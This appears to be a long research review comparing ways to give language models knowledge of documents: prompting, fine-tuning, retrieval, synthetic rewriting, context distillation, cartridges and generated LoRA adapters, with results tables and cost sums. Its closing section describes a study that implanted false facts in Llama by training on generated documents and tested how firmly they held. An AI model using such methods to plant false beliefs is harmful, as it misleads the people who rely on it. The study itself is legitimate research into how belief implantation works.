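Suppose the text is "The 2017 Chess World Cup took place in Tbilisi." At each position, the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The adjustment starts from the error on that token's score, which is the number the model turns into a probability:

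```
error = 1 − p
```

Here p is the probability the model gave to the right token. If "Tbilisi" starts with a probability of 0.01, the error is 0.99 and the adjustment is large. After several passes, p may be 0.95 and the error only 0.05, so further training on the sentence changes the model little.

By then the model can complete the sentence, but someone who knew the fact could also say which chess event Tbilisi hosted in 2017, or work out that it was in Georgia. Generalizing from a text here means answering questions that the text doesn't answer directly but whose answers follow from it.

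### The reversal curse

Fine-tuned models can fail at even the simplest step of this kind. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people. The name came first for 30 of them, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

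The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. These are exact-match scores for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is lower partly because exact match is harder on descriptions than on names. Where the model scored zero, there was no sign of partial learning either, since given a description it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

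When the sentence was in the prompt instead, the original GPT-3 models reversed the facts perfectly in seven of eight tests and scored 96.7% in the other. The tests were easy, since each prompt contained three worked examples and only one relevant sentence. Still, the models could clearly reverse a statement in their prompt, and training on the statement didn't lead them to use that ability.

The training objective helps explain why. For a sentence "A is B", training raises the sum

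```
log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is)
```

The last term rewards predicting B from A. The reversed question requires predicting A from B, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that no term in the sum rewards this. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. Order matters much less in a prompt, because the question's tokens can attend to the whole sentence.

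Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When it was given the parent from the pairs it had got right, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is more tentative than the experiment's, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training text and its developer may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

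One remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names left intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that this greatly improves answers to reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such remedies work only if training also makes the model predict the name that comes first. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate facts and does not learn a general rule for reversing them.

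Training can tie a fact to its phrasing as well as its direction. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a model with 410 million weights on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". Training four times as long didn't help.

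Earlier practice on other countries did help. When the model had first been trained on unrelated capitals in five different forms, the same training on the new facts gave 97.7% on the list form, which neither stage had used. Practice with wrong capitals still gave 63.9%, so the model was partly learning how people ask for a capital, regardless of the answer. Min and colleagues found similar results with random labels in the prompt. The much larger GPT-3 handled new wordings well after training on 30 versions of each fact, so such an extreme failure to generalize across wordings may be a problem mainly for small models or very uniform text.

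### Invented facts for Gemini

GPT-3 had to remember thousands of training sentences in one condition and read a single sentence in the other. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by putting whole training sets, or large parts of them, in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used four main sets of text:

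| Text | Size | Example | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, from the reversal-curse study | 3,600 examples | "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" | Which of four names fits a description |
| Comparisons | 100 facts, ten times each | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Which of six statements about troff and yomp follows |
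| A hierarchy of categories | 2,200 short articles | "gruds are a type of abmes" | Several kinds of inference |

The nonsense words keep the model from using what it already knows. The hierarchy copies real relations among 110 kinds of animals and objects, with "gruds" for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. The researchers scored the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt.

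On the celebrities, the model was almost always right with the full set in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among four names would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. This was because it always preferred names it had learned to predict in training, which were the wrong options. The near-zero score therefore reflects that preference as well as the missing fact, and makes the gap between prompting and fine-tuning look somewhat larger than it is.

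The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. It was large again on syllogisms, although fine-tuning also did better than chance. Some valid syllogisms can be solved by association. For example, after "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using any logic. Most forms of syllogism can't be solved this way.

The hierarchy comes closest to a real collection of documents, and it had four tests:

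- **Rephrasings** state a fact from the articles in other words, in the same direction.
- **Reversals** turn "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds".
- **Syllogisms** combine two facts, for instance that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony.
- **Held-out categories** are kinds of thing about which the articles give only one fact, the larger category they belong to. The model has to infer everything else.

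Putting a document in the prompt led to moderately better generalization overall than training on it. The prompt had some advantage on rephrasings and a larger one on reversals and syllogisms. On held-out categories, its advantage was minimal and both methods did poorly.

Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals here, which it hadn't done with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer the answer. If a text includes "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the second sentence gives eagles a trait of birds, which hints that eagles are birds. Facts in real documents usually have such connections, so fine-tuning's total failure on isolated sentences is probably a worst case.

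In some conditions, the prompt no longer had an advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better than the prompt for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on some of the hierarchy tests, including syllogisms. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the larger model's accuracy with the full set in its prompt fell considerably. Models seem to have trouble using long prompts full of unfamiliar words, which may be why the gains were smaller on the comparison and hierarchy tests than on the celebrity tests.

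A preliminary experiment used a procedure in place of facts. The model had to learn an invented operation on formulas, the "derivatoid", from solved examples. The operation turns 35^x into x^35 and sin into "meep", and has its own rule for products:

```
35^x · sin(x)   →   sin(x) · 35^x + x^35 · meep(x)
```

The test formulas combined familiar parts in new ways. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly changed the results from prompting, while the results from fine-tuning kept improving.

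### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not in its weights, a developer can have it do the reversing first and train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways before fine-tuning:

1. For each sentence, a model wrote rephrasings and whatever else followed from that sentence alone. The prompt showed it how, for example by turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
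2. For each document, a model received the whole training set as context and wrote out what followed from the document in combination with the others.

They then trained Gemini on the original and new text together. This matched the prompt's near-perfect score on the celebrities and beat the prompt on the nonsense comparisons, on syllogisms overall and on many of the hierarchy tests. It even improved answers to plain rephrasings.

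The new text adds no information from outside the training set, but it makes explicit what the original left implicit. This limits what the result shows, because a model trained on "zax are shorter than trillips" no longer has to reverse anything. The generalizing happened earlier, when a model had the documents in its prompt, and fine-tuning stored the conclusions. The method should help with the kinds of inference that the model writes down, and the researchers' prompt included a reversal among its examples.

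*New News* (2025), which used plausible invented news stories on subjects such as mathematics and coding, also found that models generalized much better from a story in the prompt than from plain fine-tuning on it. The best way to narrow the gap was to train the model on questions and answers that it had written about each story.

Both studies also found that results depend on how the training text is divided. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from their expanded text when they made each sentence a separate training example. In *New News*, putting the story in front of its own rephrasings made the model learn less. The error formula suggests that this happens because the model can copy the answer from the story, which removes most of the pressure to store it. With the story in context, the model may give the answer a probability of 0.95, which leaves an error of 0.05. Without the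 story, the probability might be 0.05 and the error 0.95.

### Were the data really matched?

Lampinen and colleagues describe their comparison as data-matched, and it was for the celebrity set, because they put the whole set in the prompt. But for the largest sets they put in only a random eighth of the documents, such as 275 of 2,200 articles, because longer prompts interfered with the model's answers and some of the facts were redundant.

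How much this removes depends on repetition. If each article has a one-in-eight chance of staying, a fact that appears in r articles survives with probability:

```
1 − (7/8)^r
```

| Articles containing the fact | Chance that it is still in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 93% |

The cut removes facts from the prompt, which makes the prompt's lead over fine-tuning more impressive than it looks. But the cut also helps, because the model would have done worse with a prompt eight times as long. The result is best read as a prompt of manageable length beating fine-tuning on the full text. Documents that can't be shortened without losing the answer wouldn't get this benefit.

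### Tasks instead of facts

Later work cites these results in broad terms. For example, *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that fine-tuning generalizes substantially worse than in-context learning on reversals and syllogisms. Earlier research on learning a task from examples had also concluded that fine-tuning generalizes worse, partly because it compared the two methods unfairly.

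Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that researchers had often compared in-context learning in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with fine-tuning in a model of 350 million. They instead used the same OPT models for both methods, with 16 examples each. In the main task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The harder test uses pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning, so a model that has only learned to look for shared words will fail. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

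The table shows how many points fine-tuning was ahead on the harder pairs, for two sets of training examples:

| Weights in the model | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

So fine-tuning wasn't inherently worse at handling unfamiliar cases. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning did better in the largest model, but the last row of the table shows a tie, because the two results used different rules for when to stop training. For the table, the researchers chose the stopping point by scores on ordinary pairs. Fine-tuning did better when they chose it by scores on the harder pairs, which a developer can do only with some examples of the cases the model will face (about 50 were enough). In another family of models, Pythia, fine-tuning still led by 6 points at 12 billion weights. Results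 varied widely with the choice of 16 examples.

### A language with no meaning

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that natural-language tests of this kind remain hard to interpret, because models may have seen the test data in training and nobody can say exactly how far one set of sentences is from another. They had 18 open-weight models, with up to 13 billion weights, learn invented languages made of strings of symbols. In one language, the symbols are digits. A block called A11 is either 6 5 or 6 4 5, a block called A12 is either 9 8 7 or 8 7, and larger blocks combine these in certain orders.

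The researchers gave the models up to 1,024 strings, either in training or in the prompt (as many as fit), with no instructions. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to correct new strings than to strings with one wrong edit. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

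After training on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from learning in the prompt varied much more between models. With up to 32 strings, which all the models could fit in the prompt, the average was 0.78 for the Qwen family and 0.59 for Llama-3, and newer or larger models weren't always better. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher, although prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

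Replacing the digits with tokens the model had rarely seen in its original training, while keeping the grammar the same, hurt learning from the prompt far more than it hurt fine-tuning. This fits Gemini's trouble with nonsense names.

For unfamiliar cases, the researchers tested the models on languages made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. The two methods tied, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. One might expect a tie, because nothing in the training strings indicates which rules will change. The answer to a reversal or a syllogism, by contrast, follows from the text, though a model can fail to infer it. The two studies therefore test different kinds of unfamiliar cases, so the tie doesn't contradict Gemini's results.

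Ghosh and colleagues still recommend prompting for altered languages because they say it leaves the model's general abilities untouched. That may be right, but their scores on those languages don't show an advantage for prompting.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two methods can reach the same accuracy but learn different things. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, each with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the labels. The model learned from the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per label, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning.

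Accuracy on new pairs was similar throughout. But when the examples were in the prompt, the model favored rules it had probably learned in its original training. It did best when the line ran along the diagonal, where the label depends on which number is larger. For other angles, it tended to draw the line too close to the diagonal. It also relied on rows and columns that contained a number from the examples. Fine-tuning produced some of the same biases, but weaker.

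When the labels of the examples in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the next label in the sequence, regardless of the numbers. It did so even when the prompt contained the pair's correct label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Fine-tuning pushed the model's internal vectors for all pairs into two clusters, one for each label. With the examples in the prompt, the vectors kept more information about the individual numbers. The paper suggests that losing this detail could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize worse. The evidence is correlational, and fine-tuning didn't generalize worse in the paper's own task. But the idea is plausible for documents, where a later question may depend on a detail that was useless for predicting the training text.

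### Rules and examples

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, asked whether a model extends what it has learned by a rule or by resemblance to examples. Suppose the examples are:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | dax |
| Red square | dax |
| Blue square | wug |
| Blue circle | ? |

The simplest rule is to label by color, which makes the blue circle a wug. Labeling by resemblance gives a tie, because the blue circle is as similar to the red circle as it is to the blue square.

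Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights. When the examples were in the context instead, these models split their answers evenly, as expected if they were judging new cases by their resemblance to the examples. This would suggest training a model when it needs to apply a rule, and using the prompt when it needs to draw on individual cases.

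That advice doesn't fit language models as well. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when given examples in its prompt, while one with 1 billion relied only on resemblance. The small transformers also learned to follow rules in context once their training included sequences that required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language provides such training and that only larger models learn this from it. They didn't test what the language models would do after training on the examples, so the direct comparison between prompting and training comes only from the small transformers.

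### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less once they are side by side:

| Study | What the model learned | What the test required | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Isolated facts | Reversing a fact | Prompt, by far |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Connected facts | Inferences from the text | Prompt, by varying amounts |
| Mosbach and colleagues | A task, from 16 examples | The same task on harder cases | Fine-tuning, or a tie |
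| Ghosh and colleagues | A pattern, from up to 1,024 strings | More of the same pattern | Fine-tuning |
| Confavreux and colleagues | A dividing line, from up to 400 pairs | More of the same | A tie |

Fine-tuning does well when the test requires the same kind of prediction as the training, as with a new string from a familiar grammar or a new pair of sentences to judge. A reversed fact requires a different kind of prediction, because the training covered only one direction. When the document is in the prompt, the model can work out what information it needs after seeing the question, whereas a fine-tuned model has to have stored that information beforehand.

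A result in Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, makes the role of quantity more precise. They measure how much a document improves a model's predictions, on average, whether it is in the prompt or in the weights:

```
improvement = stored + repair − loss
```

"Stored" is the information about the question that the prompt or the weights hold. "Repair" corrects the model's general expectations, such as what form answers take, and is the same for both methods. "Loss" is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one that the stored information allows. If a document fits in the context window, the prompt holds all of it, and fine-tuning can't store more than that. It follows that:

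```
advantage of fine-tuning ≤ loss in the prompt
```

For a short document, fine-tuning can beat prompting only to the extent that the model fails to use the document in its prompt. That failure was small for GPT-3 with one sentence in its prompt, but large for models reading rare symbols and for Flash-8B reading pages of nonsense words. It also explains how training on the model's own inferences could beat prompting without adding any information. When the material doesn't fit in the context window, this limit no longer applies, because fine-tuning can use examples that the prompt has no room for. Chlon and Huang found that the better method depended on the amount of data in a test on the air pressure around wings, which used specialized models rather than language models. With 128 designs to learn from, the trained model always won, but with 32, the model that learned in context won in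 two runs out of three.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from small or older models. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and its smaller version, neither of which is a reasoning model. Newer models use long prompts better, which should favor putting the document in the prompt, but methods of training on documents have also improved.

The strongest reason to keep the text of a contract or report available is that it is hard to predict what people will ask about it. *Latent learning* (2025) makes a similar argument from experiments on rats, which learned the layout of a maze before they had any use for it. It suggests that memories of particular experiences can be reused more flexibly later, while slower learning stays closer to the task in which it happened. A retrieved document can serve as that kind of memory for a frozen model.

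## When is it worth training documents into the weights?

A model that answers from retrieved documents has to read them again for every question. A developer whose documents rarely change could instead train the model on them once. Early comparisons of the two approaches on the same text gave little reason to do so.

### Early contests

Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022), in *kNN-Prompt*, used a form of retrieval that puts nothing in the prompt. They ran GPT-2 Large over a collection of text and stored, for each position, a vector for the text so far and the token that came next. To predict a new token, the program looked up the 1,024 stored positions with the most similar vectors and blended their next tokens into the model's prediction:

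```
p(token) = 0.7 · p_model(token) + 0.3 · p_neighbors(token)
```

The rival was the same model after one pass of further training on the same collection. These are the accuracies on three classification tasks:

| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 82.8 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Film reviews | 74.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Partisan news | 58.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

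The result is close to a tie. The retrieval method also counted synonyms of each label, which helped even without retrieval, so not all of its gain came from the stored text. Judging whether a review is positive also doesn't require the model to learn a fact.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, did test new facts. They collected Wikipedia articles about US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training had ended, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from them. They trained models either on the articles alone or on the articles plus ten paraphrases of each passage.

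| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval beat the better kind of training by 19 to 31 points, and training made all three models worse at using retrieved passages. The test somewhat favored retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection, which probably made that passage easy to find. The paraphrases were a useful clue because they helped every model, and later researchers produced far more than ten.

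### Rewriting a small collection

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B directly on 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. The model then answered questions about them less accurately than before. The researchers suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English. The collection also states most facts only once or twice, while a model may need to see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it, partly because of problems like the reversal curse.

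Their method, EntiGraph, produces that variety in two steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the important people, places and ideas in a document.
2. For each pair and each group of three, GPT-4 writes a text about how they are related in that document.

A document with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short one can yield more than a thousand different texts. The researchers generated 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the original, and trained Llama 3 8B on them. These are the percentages of 4,609 multiple-choice questions it got right:

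| | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| After training | 56.2 | 62.6 |

Training alone gave 80% of the benefit of retrieval, but the two gains mostly overlap. If the gains were fully additive, a model with both would score about 77. A developer who already had retrieval would gain only 2 points from the training.

GPT-4 wrote the training text, so some of the improvement could come from what GPT-4 already knew about the books. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the books. It scored 86.1% with the whole relevant document in its prompt, so using GPT-4 to read the documents would have helped much more than training the small model.

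Like the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training text, the new texts make explicit what the original only implied. Yang and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model, in which training stores only the relations that the text states. If a book states that Aronian won in Tbilisi and, elsewhere, that Tbilisi is in Georgia, the language model learns both but not the link between Aronian and Georgia. A generated text about Aronian and Georgia states that link. After t generated texts, accuracy is roughly:

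```
accuracy = p + C · (1 − Σ μ_k · (1 − a_k)^t)
```

Here p is the share of relations stated in the original, and C is the further share that follows from them. Some of these further relations are easier to reach than others, so they are split into groups, where μ_k is the share in group k and a_k is the chance that one generated text covers a given relation in that group. If every a_k were 0.001, 1,000 texts would cover 63% of the further relations and 3,000 would cover 95%. Returns diminish, and accuracy can't rise above p + C however much text GPT-4 writes.

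### Letting the model choose how to study

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, left the form of the rewriting to the model. It first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then applies each one separately to produce training text. The researchers generated about 4 billion words with each rewriting method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them:

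| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| None, but gold document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

A version that was given the type of test in advance scored 66.3 on the Wikipedia questions, as good as putting the gold document in the prompt. But the 8-billion-weight base model used the documents poorly. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6 with the same documents. Training can match a prompt more easily when the model fails to use much of what is in the prompt, as Chlon and Huang's inequality implies. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, putting the document in the prompt still worked much better than training.

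Adding 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training also lowered recall substantially. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text together restored it, though Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helped. They then rewrote all of Wikipedia into 1 trillion tokens. The resulting small model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3% and close to the score of a model with 671 billion weights, but it still missed about three-quarters of the questions.

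### Can training beat retrieval?

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that several of these methods leveled off below retrieval, even with 700 million generated tokens. To fix this, they trained on equal amounts of generated documents and generated questions with explained answers. They think the documents mainly teach facts and the questions mainly teach the model to recall them. Questions about an unrelated subject also helped, which supports this view. They also had the generating model focus each rewritten document on a specific question, which made the documents more varied.

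| Questions about | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books (4,609) | Llama 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| | Qwen 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical records (400) | Llama 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| | Qwen 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Company reports (150) | Llama 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| | Qwen 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six rows, but most of the leads are small. The standard error of a score is about 4 points with 150 questions and more than 2 with 400. Only Llama's 2.9-point lead on articles and books is clearly larger than chance would produce.

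The last column is more persuasive, because combining training with retrieval was best in every row and beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points. In 2023, training had made models worse at using retrieved passages, so the quality of the training text seems to matter a lot. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) offers weaker evidence that retrieval still helps after training. It reports that retrieving worked solutions improved a model on math and coding problems, even though its developer had probably trained it on a similar collection.

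### Training the model to imitate itself

The methods so far train a model on text. Context distillation trains it to behave as it would with the document in its prompt. The same model plays two parts, a teacher that has the document and a student that doesn't:

1. A model writes questions about the document.
2. The teacher answers each question with the document in its prompt.
3. The student gets the question alone, and training adjusts it until its probabilities for each token of the answer match the teacher's.

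Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

```
KL = Σ p_teacher(y) · log( p_teacher(y) / p_student(y) )
```

Suppose only two answers are possible, Tbilisi and Batumi. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student starts at 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that appears in the text.

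### Cartridges

While a model answers, it keeps the keys and values of the document's tokens in memory. This KV cache can take up many gigabytes for a long document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace it with a much smaller cache that they train while keeping the model's weights frozen.

The researchers initialize a small store with the keys and values of the document's first tokens, for example the first 2,048. The model is then given short pieces of the document and generates conversations with itself about them, starting from general requests to summarize, ask a question or suggest a use. Context distillation on these conversations adjusts the store until the model answers as if it had the text. When the store was instead trained to predict the document, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions.

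Cartridges matched the quality of reading the document with 38.6 times less memory on average across the benchmarks. The saving ranged from about 10 times on questions about medical records to 100 times on questions about scientific papers. Because a chip could serve more users at once, it produced up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

A cartridge can also hold a document that is too long for the model's context window. Llama 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers made a cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The model translated better with the cartridge than with as much of the textbook as would fit in the prompt. It did about as well with a 60,000-token selection that people had made by hand, which required no training.

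### Turning a document into a weight update in one pass

Distillation is slow because it starts over with each document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate network, Doc-to-LoRA, to predict the result. It takes the frozen model's internal vectors for a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a small change to the weights:

```
W' = W + α · B · A
```

W is one of the model's weight matrices, α sets the strength of the change, and B and A are thin matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 1,000 matrix A hold 16,000 in total. The network was trained on millions of documents to produce adapters that make the student match the teacher. It can then produce an adapter for a new document without further training.

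The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on questions that combine facts from long documents. The score is a percentage of what the model achieved when it read the documents:

| Method | Score | Time per document | Memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1 | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7 | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5 | 465 s | 59.9 GB |

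The top row is an upper limit, since nobody knows the question in advance. On short passages, Doc-to-LoRA achieved 82.5% of the score obtained by reading the passage in the prompt. For a text of 128,000 tokens, reading it in the prompt needed over 12 GB of extra memory, while the adapter needed less than 50 MB.

A loss of 14% or more is substantial. Some of the long documents also exceeded Gemma's 8,000-token window, so the model couldn't read them in full, which made its in-context performance easier to approach. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their network if it uses hundreds or thousands of questions, though that would take far longer. Newer designs may narrow the gap. The network in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weight changes for all layers together, while Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's separately.

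### A break-even sum

Suppose reading a document costs c per question, and training on it costs T once. If the trained model answers equally well and costs almost nothing extra to run, training pays for itself after N questions:

```
N = T / c
```

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips to make a good cartridge for Llama 8B. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, T is $12. This example uses a document of 100,000 tokens and the earlier price of $1 per million input tokens. Many services charge less for text they have already processed and stored (prompt caching), and I assume a 90% discount here.

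| What training replaces | c | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole document | $0.10 | 120 |
| Reading it from a cache | $0.01 | 1,200 |
| Ten retrieved passages of 150 tokens | $0.0015 | 8,000 |

Caching moves the break-even point by a factor of ten, and retrieval moves it further. But a cached document takes up as much memory as before, so a busy service that runs out of memory could still benefit from a cartridge.

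Training must be repeated each time the document changes, so whether it is cheaper than reading depends on how many questions people ask between revisions. Suppose people ask 500 questions a week and the document changes weekly. Training then costs $12 a week, which is less than reading the document without a cache ($50) but more than reading it with one (about $5). If the document changes only every four weeks, training is cheaper, at $12 per version compared with about $20 for cached reading.

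Accuracy belongs in the sum too. If training makes the model wrong on an extra share a of questions, and each wrong answer costs w, then:

```
N = T / (c − a · w)
```

With caching, c is one cent. If training adds errors on 5% of questions, it never saves money when a wrong answer costs more than 20 cents. For most legal or medical questions, that rules out any method that noticeably reduces accuracy.

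Training on hundreds of millions of generated tokens costs more. Han and colleagues estimate 18.5 chip-hours for their largest run, or about $56. If retrieval costs $0.0015 per question, that run would break even after 37,000 questions. The real cost is higher, because the estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed and counts only one of the two passes the researchers made over the text. By contrast, a Doc-to-LoRA update takes little more than one reading of the document, so it breaks even within a few questions if someone else has already paid to train the network and the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

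On cost alone, training suits a long document that rarely changes and that many people ask about, when the developer controls the hardware. If retrieval already finds the right passage, training saves little, and the better reason to train is the extra accuracy that Han and colleagues got from using retrieval and training together.

### Updating, deleting and citing

As Lewis and colleagues argued, a collection of text is easier to correct than weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in weights is also hard to trace to a source. It is hard to delete, too. To be sure a document is gone, a developer has to return to an earlier copy of the weights and repeat the training without the document or any text generated from it.

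Cartridges and adapters avoid much of this, since each is a separate file that the developer can delete or replace. *vSFT* (2026) describes keeping the text itself, editing it as needed and generating an adapter only when a question arrives. But storing one adapter per document becomes impractical when new documents keep arriving, so *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines several adapters into one of fixed size. This saves space, but removing a document then means rebuilding the combined adapter from the rest.

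A model trained on documents can name a source from memory, and Han and colleagues found that including titles and company names in the training text improved accuracy. But the prompt contains no passage for the reader to check, so if answers need citations, the developer still has to keep the documents and search them.

### Damage to other skills

Training on documents can also make a model worse at other tasks. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with LoRA adapters trained on the same material. As the adapters grew to about 1 GB, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 54.7 to 45.3, while with cartridges of similar size it fell only to 54.3. Researchers who train the weights directly usually mix in ordinary web text to limit such damage. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that Doc-to-LoRA has a different side effect, in which its adapters make the model treat every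 question as being about the document.

### Does the content hold up when someone challenges it?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts in three ways. First, they put the claim in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts Claude wrote. Second, they edited the weights thought to store the true fact. Third, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the claim was true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

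Both the prompt and the training affected related tasks. For example, a model trained on the cake claim also used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Editing the weights directly mostly did not affect related tasks.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim in the prompt often gave it up, while trained models mostly kept it and sometimes argued back. Letting a trained Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference. Training was less reliable for obvious falsehoods. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors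 in a text.

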